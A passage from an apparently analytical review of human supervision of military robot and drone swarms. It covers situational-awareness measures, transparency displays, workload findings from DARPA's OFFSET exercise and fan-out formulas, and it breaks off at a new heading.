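Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, used both methods with 29 soldiers from the officer school at Fort Benning. On a screen, each soldier moved through a simulated city and picked out armed people while a robot patrolled a separate route. From time to time the simulation paused and the soldier had to say whether their own surroundings and the robot's were safe. The soldiers' ratings of their own awareness correlated only weakly with how well they answered about their own surroundings. The correlation was about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match, and with 29 people that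 could easily be chance. However, the paper prints the SART formula with demand added and supply subtracted, the reverse of the correct signs. If the scores were also calculated that way, the weak correlation is little evidence about SART.

Wattearachchi and colleagues ran an experiment in which 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target within five minutes. The robots searched by themselves using a programmed method. Each participant read warnings about hazards, marked squares for the robots to avoid and swiped the screen to push robots in a particular direction. Participants did six tasks each, in two rounds of three, and each task stopped twice for 14 questions.

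In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance). SART scores did not correlate significantly with distance. Perception and projection were both more closely related to performance than comprehension was. These figures probably overstate SAGAT's link to performance somewhat, since the researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations. The experiment also can't settle whether the two methods agree, because the paper reports a negative correlation between their scores (−0.51) but describes them as rising together.

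For two of the three types of hazard, people rated their understanding higher in the second round, mainly because the situation felt more familiar, but their overall SAGAT scores did not change significantly. Practice did help with one of those two hazards, where the robots finished much closer to the target. Still, a platoon leader on a tenth village search could easily feel that they understood more without measurably knowing more.

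A mission's result is not a safe substitute for either measure. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), a companion paper on the same participants, reports that more than half of the robots reached the target in nearly 67 per cent of tasks. Since the robots could find targets without help, the person holding the tablet may have contributed little to some of those successes.

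### What a crew knows together

Most of the soldiers in the field trials worked in crews, where nobody needs to know everything. A common definition of team situational awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. Researchers can measure this by freezing the task, questioning everyone separately and averaging the scores, but the average doesn't show who knows what. A crew in which the drone operator knows that the lane is unsearched and the platoon leader doesn't gets the same score as a crew in which the reverse is true, although only the leader can hold back the riflemen.

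Another method, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), measures how a crew responds to an unexpected problem. Researchers record who notices the problem first, who discusses it and who acts, then compare this with the smallest set of exchanges that would have solved it. A crew scores well if the right people talked to one another and few others joined in.

*Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Kim, 2021) compared the two methods on 22 teams of three. Two members drove simulated robotic combat vehicles, and the third coordinated from a map without seeing the battlefield. In one unexpected event, a vehicle lost vision while the team was evacuating a civilian, and the other vehicle had to lead it out.

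The SAGAT and CAST scores were not significantly related (a correlation of −0.22). Teams with higher SAGAT scores overcame more of the 13 problems they faced (0.56), while CAST scores were almost unrelated to success (−0.07). This suggests that what the members knew mattered more than whether they talked in the ideal pattern. But the evidence is thin, because the participants were recruited from a university and its surroundings for their gaming experience, and nine of the 13 problems were routine requests for artillery, which teams could handle without much discussion.

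### Why watching is harder than doing

Someone who only watches a robot has to learn from a screen what a driver would learn by steering it, and has less reason to keep looking. As a result, people who monitor an automated system lose track of it and are slow to take over when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give several reasons why people who supervise an automated system struggle to take over when it fails. Their attention drifts during long periods of watching, especially when the system has been reliable. People who accept or reject a computer's decisions don't work through the problem themselves, so they understand it less well. Their skill at doing the job by hand also fades from lack of use. When the system fails, they must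 find out what state it is in before they can decide what to do.

The paper's example is a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the aircraft kept flying normally and the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Problems in a robot team can go unnoticed in a similar way. If one drone drops out and its neighbours spread out to cover its streets, the search still looks normal on the tablet, but the team is less able to cover for another loss.

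In one of the original experiments, researchers gave people an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, to help with a navigation task, then made it fail. People took longer to decide without it, and the delay was associated with low situational awareness. They lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task.

Kaber and Endsley tested how much control people should keep. Thirty students used a simulator in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the work, from fully manual to fully automatic. In half the trials, the computer handed the whole task back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other half, the researchers froze the task to ask SAGAT questions.

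Students processed the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they worked out the strategy with the computer. They missed more boxes when working entirely by hand than with any kind of automation.

Kaber and Endsley therefore recommend intermediate levels of automation, which leave the person with part of the work. A later paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), develops the same idea. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had tested it systematically and that their results were mixed. In practice, a leader could choose how the drones search the village, then leave them to do it, and would know the plan from having made it. But the leader can't stay closely involved with all eight robots, since the team is meant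 to make that unnecessary.

### What a transparent display shows

If the leader can't learn about the robots by driving them, the display has to supply what driving would have taught. In 2014 the US Army Research Laboratory published a model of what such a display should contain, called situation awareness-based agent transparency, or SAT. An agent here is any machine that observes its surroundings and adjusts its actions to reach a goal. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, set out its three levels, which are easiest to follow with the drone that has stopped above a courtyard:

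- **Level 1** is what the robot is doing, including its current state, goals and plan. Drone four is hovering, and its next task is the house to the north.
- **Level 2** is why, meaning the reasoning behind the choice and the conditions that limited it. The drone has stopped to let drone two cross.
- **Level 3** is what the robot expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Drone four should move on in twenty seconds, unless drone two is slow to clear the courtyard.

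The levels were designed to match those of situational awareness, but they describe what the display shows rather than what the leader has taken in. A leader can have a level 3 display and never look at the prediction. Level 2 also requires an accurate account of the robot's reasons, which is hard to produce for a learned policy.

Boyce and colleagues tested the model on 45 students, 15 in each of three groups. The students watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad and answered questions about it along the way. The first group saw four coloured icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw zones on the map that explained changes in those icons, such as areas of enemy shelling or jamming. The third group saw all of this, plus which zones were uncertain and a forecast of the robot's state at the end of the route.

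On one questionnaire, average trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 before the experiment to 60.7 afterwards, and fell slightly in the other two. The overall difference between the groups in how trust changed was barely significant, and no two groups differed significantly from each other. A second questionnaire showed no such effect.

Awareness hardly differed between the groups, which scored 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 per cent on the questions that everyone could have answered. A combined statistical test found some difference in the pattern of answers, but no comparison between individual groups was significant. So the extra information raised trust in one group but did not clearly improve awareness in any.

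This result is less discouraging for transparency because the researchers left out the questions that the first group's display could not answer. That was fair to the first group, but one of those questions was why the robot's resources had dropped. The second and third groups answered it correctly 86 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively, against 31 per cent for the first. People took in the reasons when the display gave them, and a commander often needs to know those reasons.

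None of the questions directly asked what would happen next, so the experiment barely tested whether people had learned anything from the forecasts. Participants paid little attention to them. Nobody in the third group named the forecast icons as useful, while 12 of the 15 named the icons for the robot's current state. Boyce and colleagues call the experiment a pilot because the groups were so small.

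Barber and colleagues got better results from a forecast that people needed for a decision. Soldiers in their simulation sometimes had to choose a route for the robot. They chose correctly 72 per cent of the time when the arrows on the screen ran the full length of each route, past any obstacles, and 55 per cent of the time when short arrows gave only the direction. The task felt more mentally demanding with the longer arrows. The simulation paused while the soldiers decided, so the experiment didn't test what they would have missed around them.

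### Every robot, or the team as one object

In another part of the same experiment, soldiers could request reports from the robot. The robot had something new to report every ten seconds, and soldiers requested a report about every twelve seconds. When people appeared on the soldiers' own street at the fastest rate, soldiers made about 9 requests per route, compared with 13 at the middle rate. Soldiers therefore check the robot less when they are busy, even if it still needs as much checking.

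If a leader wanted reports that often from each of eight robots, one would arrive about every one and a half seconds. A display for a team has to summarise, and the most drastic way is to show a single symbol for the group instead of the individual robots.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared two displays for one operator supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. One display showed all the drones, and the other showed an icon for each group. Each group repeatedly searched part of a city for the best site and moved there. The drones in a group settled on a site by building up support for it, and the operator could influence the choice. The operator also had to keep two groups from moving to the same place.

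People and drones together performed better with the group icons, and operators with different abilities did about equally well. A follow-up analysis, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), found that operators with the group display also did better on awareness questions. It suggests that clutter may have made objects harder to find for operators who saw every drone. The group display did not always score best on usability.

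Roundtree and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, which had produced conflicting results. They report that abstract group displays did worse when people had to steer a swarm to a place or around something, but as well or better when people had to recognise the structure of a group or when the communication link varied in quality. Showing individual robots can also help if the display predicts their movement. In one experiment, operators with a delayed link performed as well as those without a delay when they could see each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead.

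Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Roundtree and colleagues asked operators which site a group was choosing. That question concerns the group as a whole, so the operators never had to notice that one drone in 200 had gone astray. A person guiding robots around an obstacle needs to know where the edges of the swarm are, and a single icon doesn't show them.

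In the village, a map with eight moving icons shows where every robot is, but the leader has to remember where each has been to notice that none has visited the lane behind the mosque. A single shape spread over the village hides that gap even more, because it looks the same whether or not the lane has been searched. It could also hide a ground robot that has wandered towards the school. A sensible compromise might be to colour the streets by when a drone last saw them, show the six drones as one group, and keep a separate symbol for each armed robot. This is only a suggestion, because Roundtree and colleagues did not test such a combination.

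### More awareness, or more confidence?

Recent transparency experiments have mostly studied a narrower task than keeping track of a team. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 systematic review, found that people responded to a machine's proposals in about a third of the studies it covered. Typically, a program recommends a vehicle for a mission and the person accepts or rejects the recommendation. This tests whether people can judge a decision the machine presents to them, but not whether they would notice one that nobody had pointed out.

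On that narrower task, transparency often helps. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people with a highly transparent display made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 for a moderately transparent one, and reported a lower workload. Their trust depended, as it should, on how reliable the advice was and not on how much the display explained. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found that people used advice more accurately when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. Telling them how confident the system was did not have the same effect.

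A newer experiment is less encouraging. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave people advice on which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The advice was wrong one time in five, because the program had left out a factor such as rain on the route or had miscalculated its effect. The more transparent display let people spot these mistakes if they checked, since the symbol for an omitted factor was missing from the graph. People decided faster with this display but were no more accurate. Letting them choose how much to see did not help either, and they asked for the more transparent display on only 41 per cent of missions. When the researchers pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments, the more transparent display increased both accuracy and trust.

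Greater accuracy may not mean better oversight. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note that greater transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice, including bad advice. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. With a plain display, an operator accepts 70 of the good ones and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones, and is right 82 times. With a persuasive explanation beside each recommendation, the operator accepts all 80 good ones but rejects only 8 bad ones, and is right 88 times. Accuracy rises by six percentage points, but the operator catches a third fewer of the program's mistakes.

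People do not reliably prefer the display that works better. In the study by Barber and colleagues, soldiers also had to pick a building for the robot to watch. One design put coloured boxes around the buildings, and another also greyed out their surroundings. The soldiers rated the greyed-out version slightly more usable but chose correctly only 45 per cent of the time with it, compared with 57 per cent with the plain boxes. The surroundings apparently helped them recognise the right building.

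The effect of showing people a program's reasons also depends on how much else they have to read. In two experiments with a simulated convoy of three vehicles, a program suggested route changes. When people had information only about their current route, seeing the program's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. The reasons made little difference when people also had information about the alternative route.

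Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a non-military study, *What Is My Robot Thinking?*. Twenty-five people shared control of an assistive robot that tried to infer their goals. When the robot showed which goal it had inferred, people had to correct it less, and the person and robot agreed more closely. Showing the robot's estimate of how likely each possible goal was did not consistently improve agreement or trust.

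The experiments support showing people the fact that a decision depends on, such as the robot's inferred goal or where a route leads. They give much weaker support to the idea that adding information raises awareness in general, and some evidence suggests that added information can by itself raise trust or agreement. No participants in these advice experiments had to watch a coordinating team for an hour and spot what it had neglected. A useful test of the platoon leader's tablet would measure how often leaders discover the unsearched lane when the display has failed to flag it.

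## Can one person command a hundred robots?

In November 2021, engineers sent dozens of drones and small wheeled robots at a time through a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. This was the last exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that DARPA began in 2017 to explore how a small infantry unit might use up to 250 robots in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six field exercises of increasing complexity.

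During the last field exercise, researchers attached sensors to the person commanding one of the swarms. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that an expert with a good deal of help could give orders to about 100 robots, some of them simulated, and spend little time overloaded. Nobody measured whether the commander knew enough about the robots to notice when they were doing something wrong.

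### The mission and the headset

DARPA paid two teams of contractors to build complete swarms. Raytheon BBN led one, which Adams and colleagues belonged to and studied, and Northrop Grumman led the other. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised disease somewhere in a town of about 45 buildings, and the robots had to find and secure the people or objects that mattered most.

The organisers put up printed square markers, similar to QR codes, to represent civilians, enemy fighters, bombs, clues and targets. Some markers had a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable any robot that came too close. A robot with the right simulated weapon could disable these markers, but the toughest markers required several robots at once. The robots first searched the buildings for clues, then followed the clues to a target and tried to secure it.

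The commander worked on the second floor of a cinder-block building and could hear the drones take off but couldn't see the town. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, like a sand table. The commander could turn, enlarge and move the model with two hand controllers, and could point at a robot to see its type, battery level, simulated weapon and current task. A panel on the left listed the tactics in progress, and one on the right listed threats. A synthetic voice announced failures.

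The commander gave most orders by choosing a named tactic and a place. For the Surveil tactic, software picked five suitable drones near the chosen building, four to look at the walls and one at the roof. Each drone then planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments. The commander could also pick individual robots, which took longer.

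The team did much of the work before launch. Its mission plan grouped tactics into phases, and the commander could start a whole group with one signal. On 16 November, the opening wave took eight tactics to launch, so in that first minute the commander handled eight orders, each covering several buildings, while the software handled the individual drones.

### How the researchers estimated workload

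Adams and colleagues divided workload into five components: thinking, speaking, listening, looking and physical effort. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Separate neural networks turned these signals into a score for each component they could measure, using 30 seconds of data at a time. Every five seconds, the researchers combined the components into an overall estimate:

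estimate = 100 × (measured components + filled-in components) / 70.4

The 70.4 is the highest total in a workload model the researchers borrowed from an earlier experiment. An estimated total of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The researchers did not measure the commander's visual workload because no eye tracker would fit with the headset. They used the average from the earlier model instead. If the measured components add up to 32 and the model supplies 10, the estimate is 59.7, which is normal. But if the true visual figure was 11, the estimate should have been 61.1, which is overload.

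The earlier experiment also involved a very different job, supervising one simulated aircraft. Its threshold marks a high level of demand. It does not show when a swarm commander starts making mistakes, which nobody has established.

### Three per cent, but "frequently"

The researchers collected 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts. Of these, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in overload, or about 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. The paper also gives a figure of 3.19 per cent, which is 377 as a share of the normal estimates alone. There were no underload estimates.

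However, according to the paper's abstract, the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions can be true, because the commanders could cross the threshold often without staying above it for long. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, usually in short bursts. Adams told Oregon State University that it lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

The timing of a commander's overloaded minutes matters more for oversight than their share of the total. Being overloaded for 3 per cent of a quiet afternoon does very little harm, but if the same 3 per cent falls when robots are failing, it could include most of the decisions that needed a person.

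At Fort Campbell, overload tended to come when there was a lot to sort out. On 16 November, invited visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a two-hour shift, and the team wanted to launch every working robot and keep as many as possible moving. During those 35 minutes, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16.2 per cent) were in the overload range, compared with 57 of 1,216 (4.7 per cent) afterwards. The highest estimate of the exercise, 70.2, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether those flying home had finished their tasks or run into the enemy.

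The commander's longest unbroken overload that day came after the visitors had left. It lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many robots were still active, how many the enemy had knocked out and how many drones needed new batteries. Working out these counts was among the commander's hardest tasks that day, although they belong to the most basic level of situational awareness.

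The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The communication network kept failing, so the team had switched to 30 simulated robots, and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that still didn't work properly. The overload therefore had more to do with broken equipment than with the size of the swarm.

The number of robots is also a poor guide to overload in the other shifts. The table shows the vehicles listed for six of those shifts, though not all of the vehicles took part at once.

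| Shift | Real robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload | Average estimate | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% | 52 | 22 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% | 50 | 44 |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% | 50 | 33 |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% | 42 | 27 |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% | 48 | 29 |
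| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% | 42 | 38 |

The highest rate of overload came in a hotel conference room, where rain had forced the team to practise with 26 simulated robots. The commander measured with the largest swarm was never overloaded, but was sharing the work with a colleague. Two people and twelve shifts are too few to separate the effect of swarm size from the effects of weather, visitors, faults and the person wearing the headset. The results suggest that a commander who orders tactics instead of steering robots does not become busier with every robot added.

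That advantage disappeared when the commander had to choose robots one by one. In some shifts, the software could not reliably keep real and simulated drones apart when it assigned tasks. One commander had to pick out the simulated drones in the launch area and start only those, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people standing there. This commander described feeling "red lined" during such periods. Both commanders said that picking individual vehicles increased their workload.

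### Traffic jams at the launch area

Part of the workload came from crowding in the launch area. DARPA had deliberately kept the area small, and the robots' satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres. Before the exercise, Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, calculated that 192 drones and 14 ground robots would fit with safe gaps between them, 34 fewer than the 240 they were planning for. The team's whole fleet eventually numbered 183.

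A drone that can't find a clear route hovers and keeps looking for one, using up a battery that lasts only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander can "nudge" it, which moves it up a little before it tries again, or stop it and give it a new order. Commanders normally gave blocked drones time to free themselves, but on 16 November, with the visitors watching, the commander stepped in earlier. Adams and colleagues attribute the overload in the first five minutes to the orders for clearing these blockages and launching more robots.

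It is not clear how much the orders helped. In the first hour, 241 blockages lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer. Brown and Adams then simulated the same opening plan without the commander's extra orders, and the blockages lasted about as long. Most blockages might therefore have cleared without help, and the commander may have spent some of the busiest minutes on orders that weren't needed. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulation had no enemy to knock drones out and thin the traffic.

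Better planning could also have prevented some jams. In simulations before the exercise, spacing the drones four metres apart instead of two reduced the total time they spent blocked. In most of the arrangements tested, launching them in two or three waves instead of all at once also reduced it. Too many waves increased it again, because returning drones met others taking off. On visitor day the aim was to launch every drone immediately, which looked impressive but caused congestion.

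Brown and Adams also warn against judging congestion by the number of blockages. When drones were packed most tightly in the simulations, the number of blockages fell because each one lasted so long. By this measure, four five-second stops count as more congestion than one ten-minute stop. Counting how often a commander crosses the overload threshold can mislead in the same way.

### How far can the numbers be trusted?

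The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, on a scale from 1 to 7 that the researchers converted to a scale up to 100. These ratings were often lower than the sensor-based estimates. On 16 November, eight of the thirteen ratings fell below the estimate for the same minute, and in the shift with the network failures all ten did. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the commanders chose how much each of the five workload components counted, while the estimate weighted them equally.

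Still, the estimates and self-ratings sometimes disagree in ways that are hard to explain. Of the twelve shifts, the hotel shift with 26 simulated robots had the highest average workload estimate and the lowest average self-rating. Either the commander was working much harder than they realised, or the estimate was measuring something other than workload.

There is good evidence that stress sometimes inflated the workload estimate. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the method partly counts as physical effort. Just before the visitor-day shift, the commander rated their stress at the maximum. At 10:43, as the day's longest overload began, the physical score was 62.8. Adams and colleagues say the commander wasn't moving enough to justify a score that high and attribute it to stress and fatigue. The overall estimate at that moment was 60.6, so a slightly lower physical score would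 have put it back in the normal range.

Other errors could have gone in the opposite direction. One commander considered looking the largest part of the workload, but the researchers always used an average for this visual component. The figure therefore stayed the same even if the commander was searching frantically through icons for a missing drone. Because of a distraction on 17 November, the researchers also missed the only planned self-rating that would have coincided with a very high workload estimate.

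The equipment also worked poorly outside the laboratory. The noise meter failed in every shift, and in the five shifts where it worked for a while, only about 22 per cent of its readings were usable. The researchers replaced the rest with random values in the range of the good ones. They had no speech recordings from the first two days and only two minutes from the final shift. The workload estimates rose at plausible moments, so they are still useful for showing that workload increased when the commander had more to do. They are much less reliable for determining whether someone was overloaded 3 per cent or 10 per cent of the time.

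### How many robots, and how many people?

The number of robots in the headlines also depends on what one counts. Before the exercise, Janes reported that each team would try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles. Afterwards, C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. No single-commander shift that Adams and colleagues list had that many real vehicles. Only the last shift had more than 130, and in that shift two commanders divided the area between them and deployed 110 different vehicles.

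On visitor day, one commander deployed 103 robots, of which 74 were real and the rest simulated. Many of the real ones were deployed more than once. Simulated robots are easier to look after, since they always carry out their orders and never block one another. Many of the real robots were out only briefly, and most of the drones in the first wave were back within 15 minutes because they had finished, run low on battery or met the enemy. So "a hundred robots" is the number the commander sent out during a shift, and fewer were working at any one moment.

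The two commanders were far from typical users. Both had been on the project since October 2017, had helped develop the system, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. This matters little for the question in the paper's title, because one capable person is enough to show that something can be done. But the results are weak evidence of how well a lieutenant with two weeks' training would do while also responsible for thirty soldiers.

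The commander also had plenty of help. Safety spotters stood in the town, other team members changed the batteries, and one walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the enemy had knocked out. Someone else looked after the software that passed orders to the robots. The experimenter who recorded the commander's workload also handled some of the commander's communication, relaying messages to and from the rest of the team.

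Another member of the team, whose role matters particularly for oversight, decided which mission plan and tactics to issue and told the commander, for instance, to search a certain building in the north-west corner. The commander still chose how to carry out many of these instructions and reacted to events, but did only part of the thinking that "command" suggests. The platoon leader in the village has to decide what to search as well as give the order.

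The Northrop Grumman team made this division official. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one operator controlled 174 robots at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They also describe five roles, which the team had arrived at over several exercises by finding out how much one person could handle without becoming overloaded:

- A swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan, but gave the robots no orders directly.
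- A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics and reported back.
- A health engineer watched the network and dealt with faulty robots.
- A field operations officer organised launches, recovery and safety.
- Field support staff, eight or nine of them, moved and maintained the robots.

A network engineer from a supplier also helped. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about one person for every 12 or 13. The paper's figure of more than 150 robots per operator is correct if one counts only the person at the controls.

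Some of these jobs existed because this was an experiment with cheap drones, short-lived batteries and strict safety rules. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology improves. The split between commander and operator seems more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on batteries. DARPA's programme manager, Timothy Chung, also separated the two roles when he described the goal as "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander" in the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*.

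### Did the commander know what the robots were doing?

Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue. They did not test situational awareness or assess whether the commander's interventions were correct or timely. A normal workload reading can't replace either assessment, since a supervisor may be untroubled because they missed the problem.

At 13:31 on 17 November, a day with gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, the commander launched a mission plan, and some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The interface was not receiving the robots' positions, and the commander could not issue orders until they fixed this. Colleagues were asking for the drones to return, and the commander began trying to recall them at 13:37.

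This clearly failed the three-part test for meaningful oversight. The team knew what was wrong, and the commander was free to act but had no way to do so while the drones were falling. The workload estimate at 13:40 was 54.9, high but still normal, so anyone judging the shift by the share of time in overload would count those minutes as a success.

In another incident, the positions on the display fell at least half a minute behind. A drone travelling at five metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, nearly half the length of the mock town. The team kept giving the robots tasks, although one commander knew that the display no longer showed where they were. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. If the delay had been shorter, the commander might not have noticed that the positions were out of date.

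The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the picture quality was poor, the network had little spare capacity and the robots were often out of contact. The commander therefore relied mainly on icons and the markers the robots reported. If a drone passed a wall without reading its marker, the commander had no independent way to see what it had missed.

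The paper says that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but doesn't say how many targets they found or secured. On visitor day, the goal for the first half hour was to launch the robots and keep them busy. Meeting such a goal shows that the commander could keep a large swarm supplied with orders, which is an achievement with cheap robots in a cold building, but it doesn't show that the commander would have spotted a neglected street.

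The Northrop Grumman team published results from its searches. In one run with 100 robots, the swarm detected about 600 markers in roughly the first 20 minutes, but that count doesn't show whether the operator understood the search. The team also took part mainly in the first phase because its ground robots couldn't steer accurately enough to enter buildings. Taranta and colleagues say the operator kept sufficient situational awareness, but they report no test of it and leave a full user study for later.

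Testing awareness would have needed little more equipment. The organisers knew where they had put the markers, and their software recorded when robots found them. An experimenter was already asking for several ratings every ten minutes and could have added a factual question like those in SAGAT, such as which buildings no robot had searched yet. In the simulated shifts at the hotel, the researchers could have run the full SAGAT test.

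### Were any of the tactics learned?

Adams and colleagues don't describe any tactic as learned, although they don't list every tactic in the library. Those they describe follow instructions that people wrote, such as sending four drones to the walls and one to the roof. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET system, in which a user drew on a touchscreen where the rovers should gather, and the rovers spread out to match the drawing. The user could then compare the rovers' positions with the drawing, which is easier than working out the purpose of an unexplained movement.

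The printed markers also removed most of the need for learned recognition, because a robot that read a marker correctly could look up whether it represented a civilian or a fighter instead of having to judge a real person in a doorway. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors, or one that displayed its uncertainty, might increase the commander's workload. The exercise is therefore evidence about supervising a programmed swarm in a town where almost everything important was labeled.

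Even so, the swarm's behaviour could change from one day to the next. During the exercise, Northrop Grumman's engineers decided that drones with low batteries should land near a collection point instead of at the nearest clear spot. They rewrote the tactic, tested it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day on more than seventy drones. They could explain the change to the operator in a sentence, which is much harder with a retrained policy.

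## How does oversight weaken as the team grows?

At Fort Campbell, one expert kept about a hundred robots supplied with orders, with a lot of help from software and colleagues. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to predict fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Their formula is simple but often gives the wrong number, and its errors help to explain how oversight weakens.

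### Dividing one person's attention

Fan-out depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, which includes understanding the problem as well as giving the order. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

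share = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Suppose each drone in the village can search for 50 seconds before it needs help, and each interaction takes 10 seconds. Every drone then takes up 10 seconds of each minute, or a sixth of the leader's time, so the leader can look after six. Turning the fraction upside down gives the general formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

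With these numbers, it is 50/10 + 1 = 6.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different version, dividing the time a robot spends working by the interaction time. The two versions give the same result if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. If the robot stops and waits for instructions, the second version gives 5, because only five of the leader's six drones are working at any moment.

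A leader with six drones would also have no time for anything else, including the radio. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones would keep the leader busy for 67 per cent of the time and five for 83 per cent, so the limit by that standard is four.

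Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots each person kept active during a race. In each race, eight people searched simulated mazes for ten targets, and each person had 18 robots available. The controls were the same for all three types of robot.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
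| Bounces off and tries to continue | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round what it can see | 5.11 | 9.09 |

People also kept fewer robots active when the robots moved faster. In another race, they kept an average of 4.44 of the bouncing robots active at the slowest speed but only 1.62 at five times that speed. With the fastest of the robots that stopped, the average was 0.89, so people could not keep even one active all the time.

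### Robots that wait

The basic formula assumes that a robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, which has two main causes. The person may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed that this one needs help. Their formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the village waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out is 50/(10 + 15) + 1 = 3. The limit has halved, even though the drones are as capable as before and the leader deals with each one just as quickly.

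The new formula sets a low limit because it treats the time drones spend waiting as if it used up the leader's attention. With three drones, each on a 75-second cycle, the leader interacts with them for only 30 seconds in every 75. Counting the waiting time is reasonable when the leader hasn't noticed a problem and should have been dealing with it. But if drone two waits because the leader is helping drone five, the formula counts the same seconds twice, once as drone five's interaction and once as drone two's wait.

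In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions. Seven events forced them to change their plans in the quieter session and 13 in the busier one. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with other tasks and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. In the busier session, including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped.

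The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds. A less automated version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones' current problems.

Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The researchers also had to infer when someone had missed a problem. If a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing, the researchers counted that time as lost awareness. Someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it would count as unaware, so the 264 seconds may be too high.

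### Testing the formula

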